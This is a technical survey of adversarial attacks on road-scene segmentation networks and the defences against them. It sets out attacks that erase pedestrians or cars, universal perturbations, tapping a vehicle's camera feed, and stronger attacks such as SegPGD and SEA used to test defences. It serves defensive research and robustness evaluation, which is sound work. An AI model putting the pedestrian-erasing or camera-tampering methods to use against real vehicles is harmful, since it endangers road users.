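# Defending road-scene segmentation networks against adversarial attacks: the classes of defence and how well they work

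## How road images are segmented and how small changes mislead the network

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a label from a fixed list, such as road, car, pedestrian or sky. Automated vehicles can use it to identify and locate what is in front of them from a camera image. Segmentation networks are neural networks that have learned this task from thousands of hand-labelled street photographs. As with other image-recognition networks, an attacker can compute a change to the image, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the labels wrong. The network may label a pedestrian as road, for example, or jumble the labels across the whole street. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation, and the procedure that computes it an adversarial attack. They extended these attacks from whole-image classification to segmentation around 2017 and have since looked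 for defences that clean the image, change the network or put other models around it. How well a defence works depends on the attack it faces, and the attacks exploit the same calculation that produces the labels.

### From pixels to labels

The network receives a colour image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. An image of 2048 × 1024 pixels, a common size in this research, contains about 6.3 million numbers. For every pixel, the network returns a probability for each class, and the pixel's label is the class with the highest probability. A pixel with a 51% probability of being a pedestrian gets the same label as one with 99%. To change a label, an attacker only has to make another class more probable than the current one.

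Most segmentation networks work in two stages. An encoder passes the image through many layers of small filters, called convolutions, and gradually shrinks the grid, so each remaining cell summarises a larger patch of the street. A decoder then enlarges this coarse summary to full size, often using the output of earlier layers, which retains sharp edges.

In *ICNet for Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on High-Resolution Images*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2017) aimed to make segmentation fast enough for uses such as driving. The most accurate networks of the time took about a second per full-size image on a high-end graphics card. ICNet takes the image in three sizes. Only the quarter-size copy goes through a deep, computationally heavy encoder, which produces a rough map of what is where. The half-size and full-size copies pass through much lighter layers that restore blurred boundaries and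 small objects, and the decoder fuses all three. The quarter-size copy alone gave a score of 59.6% in 18 milliseconds. Using all three raised the score to 67.7% and the time to 33 milliseconds, or about 30 frames per second.

Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021) attacked ICNet in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*. The public reimplementation they used scored 67.26% and processed about 19 images of 1024 × 2048 pixels per second on a Tesla P100 graphics card.

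That is modest by current standards. *A3-FPN* (2026) reports 79.9% to 81.5% on the same images for a network built on the widely used ResNet-50 encoder. The gap is smaller among networks designed for speed. *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on FPGA for Autonomous Vehicles Using LMIINet* (2025) lists one at 72.0% and 100 frames per second. Speed is still a problem, and the in-car networks in *An Efficient Semantic Segmentation Decoder for In-Car or Distributed Applications* (2025) managed 4.5 to 16.5 frames per second on full street scenes even after a large improvement. The results on ICNet therefore show what attacks did to one fast network of an earlier generation, but the need for speed that shaped ICNet remains, and it limits any defence that adds computation.

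### The street images and the scores

All of these percentages come from Cityscapes, a dataset that Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues recorded from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German (*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, 2016). Annotators outlined every object by hand in 5,000 of the images, which took more than an hour and a half per image. Of these images, 2,975 are for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, and the test labels are kept secret. The annotators used 30 classes, 19 of which count towards the score. When two people labelled the same image, they agreed on 96% of the pixels, so even a perfect network would not reach 100%. The team deliberately did not record in heavy rain or snow, so results on Cityscapes apply to fair-weather streets.

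The simplest score is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that the network labels correctly. It flatters networks on street scenes, where road, buildings and sky cover most of the image. The usual alternative is intersection over union, or IoU. For one class it divides the pixels where prediction and truth overlap by all the pixels that either of them assigns to the class:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

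For a given class, TP (true positives) is the number of pixels the network correctly labels as that class, FP (false positives) is the number it wrongly labels as that class, and FN (false negatives) is the number of pixels in that class that it labels as something else.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and a pedestrian covers 200 of them. The network labels 180 pixels as pedestrian, and 150 of those labels are correct. It has missed 50 pedestrian pixels and wrongly labelled 30 others, so the IoU for pedestrians is 150 / (150 + 30 + 50), or about 65%. If every other pixel is right, pixel accuracy is 99.2%. If an attack then makes the network miss the pedestrian entirely, while every pixel outside the pedestrian is labelled correctly, the IoU for pedestrians drops to zero but pixel accuracy only drops to 98%.

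Averaging the IoU over all classes gives the mean IoU, or mIoU. Cordts and colleagues pool the pixel counts over the whole test set before dividing, while some other authors score each image and then average the scores, which yields different numbers. The mean can also hide a serious failure, because with 19 classes, losing one completely lowers mIoU by at most 100/19, or 5.3 points, even if that class is pedestrians. Cordts and colleagues also warned that IoU favours objects that cover a large area, and proposed a second score that gives small cars and distant people more weight.

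### Computing the perturbation

An attack needs a limit, because an attacker without one could replace the whole image with a picture of a different street. The standard limit is the perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any colour value may change. Some authors give ε in brightness levels (ε = 8) and others give the same limit as a fraction of the range (8/255). At ε = 10, a person notices the noise only on closer inspection.

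To find a damaging change within the budget, the attacker borrows the machinery of training. Training computes a loss, a single number that grows as the predicted labels depart from the correct ones, and adjusts the network's weights to lower it. For segmentation the loss is normally an average over all pixels, although researchers have since designed attack losses that weight the pixels unequally. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image, in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

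x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the image, y the correct labels and J the loss. For each colour value, the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises. The sign function keeps only the direction. With ε = 8, a red value of 120 becomes 128 if its gradient is positive and 112 if it is negative. Almost every value in the image changes by the full ε in a single step.

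Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small shifts matter by considering a unit that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total grows by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of the weights. Each shift is small, but the effect grows with the number of inputs, and an image has a great many. Random noise of the same strength has far less effect because its contributions to the total largely cancel out. A deep network is more complicated than a single sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the common designs behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. Their main evidence was that such a crude method works.

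FGSM takes the slope at the original image and trusts it all the way to the edge of the budget. The slope can change on the way. An iterated attack takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it bears the name projected gradient descent, or PGD:

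xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any pixel value that has changed by more than ε back to the nearest allowed value. With α = 3 and ε = 8, a value of 120 that increases at every step goes to 123, then 126, then 128, because 129 would exceed the limit. A single step of size ε from the original image is the same as FGSM.

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget for each of several small images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Each of their images showed a single digit or object and had one label, whereas a street scene has two million labels, and a change that makes one label wrong may make another right again. PGD is still the natural attack to use on segmentation networks, but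 the failure of a short run is weak evidence that a network is robust.

The experiments on ICNet may be an example of this. Bär and colleagues ran their iterated attacks in steps of one brightness level, which at ε = 8 meant ten steps. One of the attacks did more damage in its one-step version than in its iterated one, the reverse of what researchers had found for classification. Arnab and colleagues had seen the same on Cityscapes in 2018, though not on a second dataset, and suspected a peculiarity of the data. They may be right, but the search may also have been too short, since ten steps are only two more than the eight needed to reach the edge of the budget.

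The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning the attacker accepts any wrong labels. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong labels in advance. The formula then uses these target labels t instead of the correct ones, and the sign flips because the attacker now wants a *low* loss.

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, t))

One simple target is the class that the network rates least likely. Bär and colleagues tried this on ICNet with a budget of 8. The perturbed image looked nearly unchanged, but the labels were badly scrambled. Output this conspicuously wrong might be rejected as impossible by a later stage of the driving software. Assion, Schlicht and colleagues list subtler aims in *The Attack Generator*. An attacker may want the network to output the same empty street whatever the camera sees, remove one class and keep everything else, or change the apparent size of pedestrians so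 that the vehicle misjudges their distance. They demonstrated the last aim by enlarging a pedestrian in ICNet's output.

### What the attacker has to know

Every formula so far contains the gradient with respect to the image, and computing that gradient requires the network's structure and weights. An attack by someone who has both is a white-box attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box attacks as those made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption. Researchers study them anyway to test a system or a defence against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit images and see the outputs. NIST calls everything in between gray-box.

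For driving, Assion and colleagues split the black-box case further, by whether the attacker sees class probabilities or only final labels, and by whether the number of queries is limited. The hardest case for the attacker allows no queries. Even then, anybody can film traffic, so an attacker can train a substitute network on street images, create a perturbation through a white-box attack on the substitute, and hope that it also works on the network deployed in the vehicle. An early experiment on Cityscapes showed that how well this works depends on the attacker's aim.

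### Erasing pedestrians

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) describes both that experiment and the attack that has most troubled people who work on driving. The attack aims to hide every pedestrian while leaving a street scene that still looks plausible.

The attacker has no hand-made labels for the frame, so the attack starts from the network's own prediction. The attacker takes every pixel that the network labels as pedestrian and gives it the label of the nearest pixel that is not labelled pedestrian. A person standing on the pavement in front of a wall is relabelled as pavement and wall. The result is the target t, and iterated gradient steps within the budget then drive the network's output towards it. To deal with the pull between pixels, Metzen and colleagues drop a pixel from the loss once the network predicts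 its target label with more than 75% confidence, so that later steps concentrate on the remaining pixels. Bär and colleagues call the attack the dynamic nearest neighbour method. It suits a moving vehicle because the target changes with the scene.

On ICNet, with a budget of 10, the attack erased the pedestrians from one Cityscapes image and the cars from another, and seemed to leave everything else intact. Over the whole validation set, mIoU fell from 67.3% to 57.6%. This score understates the harm, because a vehicle that cannot see pedestrians is seriously impaired even if the network keeps six sevenths of its mIoU. Deleting one class out of 19 can lower mIoU by at most 5.3 points, and the attack lowered it by 9.7, so the other classes must have suffered as well, through the filled-in pixels or through stray errors elsewhere. The two example images are therefore probably somewhat cleaner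 than the average case.

The attack is hard to carry out. The attacker needs the network's weights or a good substitute, and must intercept each frame before it reaches the network and compute a new perturbation for it. At ε = 10, the procedure of Bär and colleagues takes 12 steps. On their P100 card, 12 forward passes through ICNet take more than 0.6 seconds, not counting the gradient computations, and a camera running at 20 frames per second delivers a dozen new frames in that time. Faster hardware shortens this delay, and a perturbation that doesn't have to be recomputed for each frame avoids it.

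### One perturbation for every frame

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that misleads the network when added to almost any image. Metzen and colleagues were not sure beforehand that such patterns would exist for segmentation. Each output label depends on a wide area of the image, and these areas overlap, so an attacker cannot tune the pattern for one label without affecting neighbouring labels.

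A single fixed pattern can mislead the network on many different images. To make one, the team used the same iterated targeted attack but followed the gradient averaged over many training images at each step. For hiding pedestrians, they had to put nearly all of the weight in the loss on pedestrian pixels, because these are so few; without the weighting, the pattern hid only 41% of them. They also built the pattern from repeated square tiles, which leaves fewer values to optimise and so makes the pattern less likely to fit only the training images. They tested it on unseen validation images against FCN-8s, an early segmentation network. At ε = 10, the pattern hid 92% of the pixels that the network had previously labelled as pedestrian and left the labels of 86% of the background pixels unchanged. At ε = 2, it hid 34% of the pedestrian pixels. A second pattern was designed to make the network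 output the same unrelated street scene for every image, and 91% of the pixels received the intended label.

In the same paper, Metzen and colleagues tested whether the attack transfers to another network. They took the fixed-scene pattern computed on FCN-8s and added it to the input of PSPNet, a stronger network that had played no part in computing the pattern. PSPNet's score fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but its output overlapped with the intended scene by only 9.5%. An attacker without access to the weights could thus ruin the output but not choose what replaced it. This result comes from one pattern and one pair of networks, so it may not hold for other pairs. Still, it suggests that only white-box attackers, who have access to the weights, are likely to make pedestrians disappear without obvious signs of failure in most cases, while a wider range of attackers could make the network fail visibly.

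Bär and colleagues also tested Fast Feature Fool, a universal attack that uses no street images. It searches for a pattern within the budget that activates all of the network's layers as strongly as possible, on the theory that this will drown out the real scene's contribution. At ε = 10 it cut ICNet's mIoU from 67.3% to 4.6%. That is lower than the roughly 10% that Cordts and colleagues got by ignoring the image and always assigning each position its most frequent label. Cars and pedestrians vanished from the segmentations of all four scenes that Bär and colleagues printed, but the segmentations also no longer resembled streets.

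Newer models are also vulnerable. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) uses universal perturbations to attack models that segment whatever object a user names or points to. On one dataset, mIoU fell from 78.42% to 3.96%, and perturbations made for one model also degraded others. *UniAda* (2026) uses one perturbation for a whole recorded drive to attack a different kind of network, which predicts steering angle and acceleration directly from camera images.

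### Ways into the camera data

Metzen and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not directly give an attack in the physical world, since it requires exact control over the digital image. The attacker must alter the image after the camera captures it and before it reaches the network. Bär and colleagues point to cooperative perception as one way to do this. Vehicles using it exchange sensor data over radio, so one of them could send poisoned images to all others in range.

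An attacker can also alter images through the vehicle's wiring. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) describes a tap on the Ethernet cable between the camera and the driving software, with separate attacker-controlled hardware that alters the images in transit. With a universal perturbation, this hardware would need to do little more than add a fixed number to each colour value. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) describes a similar attack, using a tool that inserts fake image regions, such as a stop sign, into the video stream. This demonstrates the write access that an adversarial perturbation would need, although the inserted regions are forgeries rather than perturbations.

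Researchers disagree about how this compares with attacks from outside the vehicle. The camera-spoofing paper considers the network route easier, because an outside attacker has to set up special equipment at planned spots along the road. But *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of attack routes, stresses that physical attacks need no lasting foothold in the vehicle and that attackers can repeat them in many places with cheap objects. These views can both be true, because the difficulty depends on whether the attacker is after one particular vehicle or any passing one.

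Attackers can mislead a network physically in several ways. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025) lists strong light and lasers aimed at the camera, and ultrasound that shakes its stabiliser until the picture blurs. A sticker on the lens is the closest physical equivalent of a universal perturbation, since it alters every frame in the same way. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) used one to make a classifier mistake a keyboard for a computer mouse from most angles. *The Translucent Patch* (2020) applied the idea to object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, with a design meant to hide every instance of one class without affecting the others. Neither attacked a segmentation network, and both require physical access to the camera. A printed adversarial patch, a visible pattern on a poster or similar surface, needs no such access and misleads the network once it comes into view.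 *OmniPatch* (2026) seeks a single patch that works against segmentation networks of quite different designs.

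## Sorting defences by what they change

These attacks all require that the altered image reaches the network intact, that the network segments it wrongly, and that nothing else in the vehicle detects the problem. A defender can try to prevent any of these, and most classifications group defences in the same way.

### Three classes and two aims

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) sorts defences into three classes. In the first, modified training or input, the defender changes the images that the network learns from, or changes each new image before the network receives it. For example, saving every camera image as a JPEG discards fine detail, including some of the perturbation. In the second, the defender modifies the network itself, for example by adding layers or changing the loss. In the third, the defender adds external models that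 run alongside the network at test time, which means whenever the finished network processes new images, as it does while a vehicle is driving.

A modified network and an add-on can look alike, since both may involve extra layers. Akhtar and Mian separate them by whether the original network changes. A modification changes its structure or weights during training, whereas an add-on leaves it as it was and attaches something afterwards. A carmaker that buys a trained network and cannot retrain it can still filter the images or add a model, but cannot modify the network.

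The survey also divides modified networks and add-ons by their aim. A complete defence tries to make the segmentation network label the street correctly even when the image has been attacked. A detection-only defence just flags an attacked image so that later stages can reject it. "Complete" refers only to the aim, so a complete defence may recover only part of the lost mIoU.

Akhtar and Mian use "rectifier" for a component that alters an attacked image so that the network makes the same prediction as it would on the clean image. That prediction may be wrong. If the network labels a distant cyclist as a pedestrian on the clean image, a perfect rectifier restores that mistake, which counts as an error when the output is scored against hand-made labels but not when it is scored against the clean output.

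Detection alone is not enough for a moving vehicle, which can't simply drop a suspicious frame and move on as a photo-sorting service can. The vehicle still needs to know where the road is, so it has to fall back on another sensor or slow down. False alarms can also be frequent even when the error rate is low. With a camera running at 20 frames per second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean frames raises a false alarm every five seconds on average.

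### Similar schemes under other names

In March 2019, Qiu, Liu and colleagues published a second scheme in *Review of Artificial Intelligence Adversarial Attack and Defense Technologies*, dividing defences into modifying data, modifying models and using auxiliary tools. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) adopted this scheme and defined its terms in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, a review of attacks on devices that read brain waves, heartbeats and other body signals. Data modification changes the training set or the input at test time. Model modification changes the protected model directly. Auxiliary tools are additional machine-learning models that make the protected one more robust.

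By these definitions, Qiu and colleagues' scheme is almost the same as Akhtar and Mian's, but it does not separate correcting from detecting. Its "auxiliary tools" category includes both MagNet, which rejects images that look too unlike clean ones, and Defense-GAN, which replaces the input with a similar image from a generator trained on clean images.

Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, described the field as still developing along the three lines from 2018, but they worded the classes differently. The classes were now altering the model, transforming the input and adding external modules, mainly detectors. The input class no longer included training.

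Akhtar and colleagues also gave certified defences their own section, citing their common objective, though they acknowledge that most of these methods alter the model. A certified defence guarantees that no perturbation within a given budget can change the result. The defender either computes the smallest perturbation that would break the defence or proves that it must exceed a certain size. A separate section is reasonable in a survey, but it mixes two criteria by combining what a defence changes with what it guarantees. Certification works better as a property recorded alongside a defence's class.

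*Adversarial Amendment is the Only Force Capable of Transforming an Enemy into a Friend* (Yu, Chen and Gan, 2023) is a similar case. This work on object detection and segmentation sorts defences into data, models and auxiliary tools, but places its own method outside that scheme. The method trains the network on partly perturbed images, with separate normalisation layers and a modified loss, so it changes both the data and the model. It differs from the defences mainly in its purpose, which is to raise accuracy on clean images.

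Bär and colleagues, writing about driving, classify defences only by whether they are tied to one network. A model-specific defence changes the behaviour of a particular network. The same method may suit many networks, but it has to be applied to each one separately. A model-agnostic defence cleans the image instead, so the same step can serve any network without retraining. Updating the network therefore means repeating any model-specific defence, while an image filter can stay in place.

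"Agnostic" refers only to the network, so an agnostic defence can still depend on the kind of scene. Image quilting, one of the two filters that Bär and colleagues tested, replaces each small patch of the image with a similar clean patch from a stored collection. They built that collection from Cityscapes, and a vehicle in a snowy city might need a different one. Their split also has no obvious place for an external detector, which changes neither the network nor the image.

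### Defences that change place

Adversarial training is the hardest defence to classify. The defender attacks images during training and teaches the network their correct labels, which changes both the training data and the network's weights. Qiu and colleagues list it under modifying data. Bär and colleagues call it model-specific, since only the retrained network benefits. In their 2018 survey, Akhtar and Mian put adversarial training in general under modified training, but mentioned the version by Mądry and colleagues, which uses PGD attacks, among the modified networks. By 2021, Akhtar and colleagues were treating it as the most common way of altering the model. Adding up the evidence for each class across these surveys would therefore mean counting one of the largest bodies of work under different classes.

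Adversarial training can reasonably be classed as a change to the data or to the network. It leaves the network's structure and speed the same, which supports calling it a data change. But it also changes the weights, which determine what the network does, and a defender who cannot retrain the network cannot use it.

Feature squeezing is harder to classify because its class depends on how it is used. Xu, Evans and Qi proposed it in 2017 as a way to detect attacks. The defender makes simplified copies of the image, one with fewer colour levels and one with some blurring, and runs the network on the original and the copies. If the predictions differ a lot, the defender treats the image as adversarial. Suppose the defender reduces 256 brightness levels to 8. A perturbation that changes a pixel from 120 to 126 then disappears, because both values fall in the level from 96 to 127, but a change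 from 126 to 132 crosses into the next level and survives. The method relies on clean images keeping their labels when simplified and attacked images changing theirs. In segmentation, a defender could compare the label maps pixel by pixel.

Akhtar and Mian call feature squeezing a detection-only add-on and describe its two squeezing steps as external models, although neither step has to be learned. Both Qiu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues list it under modifying the model. A defender could also use it as an input change, like JPEG compression, by feeding only the squeezed image to the network and keeping the resulting prediction.

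Learned image cleaners also fall into different classes depending on who sorts them. Qiu and colleagues class Defense-GAN as an auxiliary tool, while Akhtar and colleagues class it as an input transformation and concede that learned compression could also count as a module added to the model. In 2018, Akhtar and Mian listed a related method as an add-on, even though it trains the protected network jointly with a generator of perturbations. They justified this by saying that its inventors propose to train any network this way. That reason concerns how widely the method applies, and the classification conflicts with their own rule that an add-on leaves the original network intact.

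The teacher-student defence of Bär and colleagues adds a second network, the student, which keeps adapting to make it harder for an attacker to keep up. A simple vote then combines the outputs. They call this defence model-specific, although under the other two schemes a second network that runs at test time looks much more like an add-on or an auxiliary tool. Both labels can apply, because a student can be an addition and still be tied to one teacher.

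Even correction and detection overlap. Akhtar and Mian classify MagNet only as a detection method, but it also corrects images. It rejects those that lie far from the clean images it was trained on, and adjusts nearer ones before passing them on for classification.

### Four questions for placing a defence

Most of these disputes become harmless if one describes a defence before naming its class. It helps to compare the defended system with the undefended one and ask:

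1. What differs at training: the images, the labels, the loss, or nothing?
2. What differs in the deployed network, in structure and in weights?
3. What extra runs at test time, and did anyone have to train it?
4. Does the system correct the output, only flag the image, or do both?

A defence is an added model if it runs another trained model, or a check on the output, outside the deployed network. Of the remaining defences, those that change the structure, the loss or the labels are network changes. Those that change only the images, whether in training or while driving, are data changes, even if retraining produces new weights. Adversarial training and fixed alterations of the image therefore count as data changes, and learned image cleaners count as added models.

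| Defence | Training | Deployed network | Extra at test time | Output | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Unchanged | Unchanged | Fixed compression of the image | Corrected | Data |
| Image quilting | Unchanged | Unchanged | Replacement of image patches from a stored collection | Corrected | Data |
| Adversarial training | Attacked images | New weights | Nothing | Corrected | Data |
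| Defensive distillation | Network's own class probabilities as labels | New weights | Nothing | Corrected | Network |
| Feature denoising | Denoising layers trained with the rest | New layers and weights | Nothing outside the network | Corrected | Network |
| Extra "attacked" class | Attacked images with a label of their own | One more output class, new weights | Nothing | Flagged | Network |
| Feature squeezing | Unchanged | Unchanged | Squeezed copies and a comparison | Flagged | Added model |
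| MagNet | Detector and cleaner trained on clean images | Unchanged | Detector and cleaner | Both | Added model |
| Defense-GAN | Generator trained on clean images | Unchanged | Generator | Corrected | Added model |
| Teacher-student voting | Second network trained | Unchanged | Second network and a vote | Corrected | Added model |

A few of these classifications are judgement calls. Defensive distillation could count as a change to the data, because it trains the network on class probabilities instead of plain labels. But Akhtar and Mian treat it as a change to the model, as do Qiu and colleagues, and there is little to gain from classifying it differently here.

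The convention also separates JPEG compression from Defense-GAN, although both clean the image before it reaches the segmentation network, because a learned cleaner is itself a neural network that someone has to train, store and protect. Akhtar and Mian report an early experiment in which learned denoisers reduced adversarial noise, but stacking them with the original network could leave the combination more vulnerable than the original network alone.

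Some defences need two entries. Gradient regularisation, for instance, changes the network by penalising it during training if small changes in the input sharply alter its output. But Akhtar and Mian note its very good results in combination with adversarial training. Combined results do not show how much each part contributes, so a fair comparison of classes must also test the parts separately.

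### What three classes hide

Recent surveys use finer divisions. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026), posted in July, has eight categories: training, architecture, input transformation, detection, uncertainty, optimisation, information theory and hybrids. Detection gets its own category, and defences that change the training no longer share one with defences that transform the input. But the list mixes several criteria. "Architecture-based" refers to the thing changed, "detection-based" to an aim, and "information-theoretic" to a kind of mathematics. A detector that flags images on which the network is unusually uncertain would fit at least two categories, so placement is no less ambiguous than with three.

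*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering robots and vehicles, sorts defences by when they apply. It separates robust training from robust inference, which protects the system while it runs, and divides robust inference into measures applied to inputs and measures applied to outputs. Adversarial training clearly belongs under robust training. Feature squeezing would presumably fall under output measures, because these include comparing predictions across altered versions of an image.

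Even so, the survey's table lists two methods for adversarially fine-tuning an image encoder under training, but its text lists them under inference. The table also uses "adversarial training" for methods that prepare object detectors for fog and haze, where there is no attacker. Only one of the table's 16 visual defences protects a segmentation network. A reader who wants evidence about road segmentation therefore has to check which task and threat each defence addresses, not just its category.

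Two defences in the same class can also differ widely in how much computation they need and in other practical respects. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, rated 30 defences on real-time capability, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and resource efficiency. Adversarial training adds no computation in the vehicle, but Wu and colleagues put the increase in training computation at 3 to 30 times. Image quilting needs no retraining, but has to search a large collection of patches for every frame.

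Defences that add models vary just as much in how much computation they need. Feature squeezing with two squeezed copies needs three runs of the network per frame. ICNet handled about 19 images per second in the tests by Bär and colleagues, so three runs in sequence would cut that to about 6, and the squeezing and comparison would slow it further. A small detector that reads the network's internal signals might need far less computation.

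An added check may also use a second source of information. Wu and colleagues describe a detector that compares the heart's electrical signal with blood pressure. Both reflect the same heartbeat, so tampering with one makes them disagree. A vehicle could similarly compare the labels from its camera image with distance measurements. An attacker who controls only the camera image would then have to keep the labels consistent with those measurements, which is a different challenge from fooling a second network that uses the same pixels.

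Finally, knowing a defence's class is little help in predicting how well it works. Yu and colleagues tested one representative of each class on four object detectors: adversarial training for data, defensive distillation for models and MagNet for auxiliary tools. Under their stronger PGD attack, an undefended Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, lost 11.1 points from its score of 37.0 on clean images. With the three defences it lost 6.8, 6.7 and 6.6 points respectively. The defences were also within 0.3 points of one another on the other detectors under this attack.

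The three may not be equally good. Yu and colleagues used the standard FGSM and PGD attacks, and Akhtar and Mian had already reported that Carlini and Wagner could defeat both defensive distillation and MagNet with other attacks.

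## Testing a defence with attacks built for segmentation

A defence can look effective only because the attack was weak. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran PGD with a budget of 8/255 against a PSPNet adversarially trained on Cityscapes. The network's mIoU was 28.8% after 10 steps, 17.3% after 20, 9.3% after 40 and 4.0% after 100. An undefended PSPNet had already dropped to 1.0% after 10 steps. The training had mainly made a damaging perturbation slower to find, but a tester who stopped at 10 steps could have mistaken this for partial robustness.

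Running PGD for longer is one remedy, but it takes a lot of computation. PGD is slow partly because of its loss function, and a better one can remove that source of delay.

### Why cross-entropy keeps pushing on wrong pixels

An attack on a segmentation network has to change hundreds of thousands of labels with a single perturbation. PGD adds up the loss gradients from all the pixels and steps in the direction of the sign of the sum, so pixels with larger gradients have more influence on the step.

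The usual loss for each pixel is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to the pixel's correct class. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, worked out how a pixel's influence depends on p_y. The network first computes a raw score u_k for each of the K classes and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A pixel's contribution to the image gradient is the product of two factors: how the loss changes with the scores, and how the scores change with the image. For cross-entropy, the first factor is p_y − 1 for the correct class and p_k for every other class. Its squared length is

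‖∇ᵤL‖² = (1 − p_y)² + Σ p_k², summed over the wrong classes k

The wrong classes share a total probability of 1 − p_y. Their sum of squares is smallest when they share it equally, which gives (1 − p_y)² / (K − 1). It can never exceed 1 − p_y, because squaring a probability never makes it larger. Adding (1 − p_y)² to each of these limits gives

K/(K − 1) · (1 − p_y)² ≤ ‖∇ᵤL‖² ≤ (1 − p_y)² + (1 − p_y)

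Both limits rise as p_y falls, so the pixels that are already most wrong have the most influence. If only one wrong class has any probability, the gradient's length is exactly √2 · (1 − p_y). This is 0.14 for a pixel that the network labels correctly with 90% confidence, and 1.40 for a pixel whose correct class is down to 1%. The second pixel has about ten times the influence, although lowering its p_y further changes neither pixel accuracy nor mIoU.

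The bounds cover only the first factor. The second also differs between pixels, so the bounds describe a tendency, not each pixel's exact influence. But Gu and colleagues saw the same tendency when they tracked the loss during attacks, with the wrongly labelled pixels soon accounting for most of it.

### Giving the pixels different weights

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues proposed, splits the loss into a sum over the correctly labelled pixels and a sum over the wrongly labelled ones. It multiplies the first by 1 − λ and the second by λ, and λ grows with the step number t out of T steps in total:

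λ(t) = (t − 1) / 2T

In a 100-step attack, only the correctly classified pixels count at the first step. At step 51, λ is 0.25 and a correct pixel counts three times as much as a wrong one. By step 100 they count almost equally. Gu and colleagues also tried ignoring the wrong pixels throughout or giving them a small fixed weight, but neither lowered mIoU as far. If the attack ignores the wrong pixels, later steps can accidentally make them right again.

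The weight in SegPGD jumps whenever a pixel's predicted label flips between correct and incorrect. At the first step, a pixel with 51% for the correct class and 49% for a rival has a weight of 1, and a pixel with the percentages reversed has a weight of 0. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) replaces the jump with a smooth weight, the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. This equals p_y / ‖p‖, the correct class's probability divided by the length of the probability vector. The same two pixels have weights of 0.72 and 0.69 under CosPGD, and the weight falls to 0.01 when the correct class's probability is 1%.

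Croce and colleagues instead changed the loss. One of their losses is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answer. Unlike cross-entropy, it has a maximum, and its gradient shrinks to zero as p_y, the predicted probability of the correct class, approaches zero. By their derivation, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by ½ · p_y · log((1 + p_y) / p_y). This factor is 0.34 for a pixel where p_y is 90% and 0.02 where it is 1%. Such a loss would be a handicap in training, because a network could hardly learn from its worst mistakes, but it suits an attacker, who has already succeeded on those pixels.

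Their second loss, masked cross-entropy, drops every pixel that is already wrong. This risks the problem Gu and colleagues described, where pixels flip back and forth between right and wrong. Croce and colleagues suspect that this matters less with a large budget, when most flipped pixels are far from flipping back. Their results fit this explanation, since masked cross-entropy tended to be the best single attack on pixel accuracy at larger budgets and Jensen-Shannon at smaller ones.

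The third loss targets mIoU. An attacker cannot lower the pooled mIoU directly one image at a time, because it depends on the pixel counts of the whole test set. But for any class,

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN)

and the right-hand side is the share of that class's pixels that the network finds. The average of these shares over the classes is therefore an upper limit on mIoU. Within it, each correct pixel counts as 1 divided by the total number of pixels in its class, so the attacker can reduce the limit image by image. The third loss is masked cross-entropy with these weights, using class sizes from the training images. A pedestrian pixel then counts for far more than a road pixel. This loss gave the lowest mIoU of any single attack in 15 of 18 comparisons.

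### The SEA ensemble and the search procedure

The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs all three losses for 300 steps each and keeps the result that is worst for the network. Croce and colleagues noticed that PGD sometimes got stuck when confined to the perturbation budget, whatever the loss. Each run therefore starts with twice the allowed budget for 90 steps, shrinks the perturbation to 1.5 times the budget for another 90, and uses the actual budget for the last 120. An automatic rule chooses the step size.

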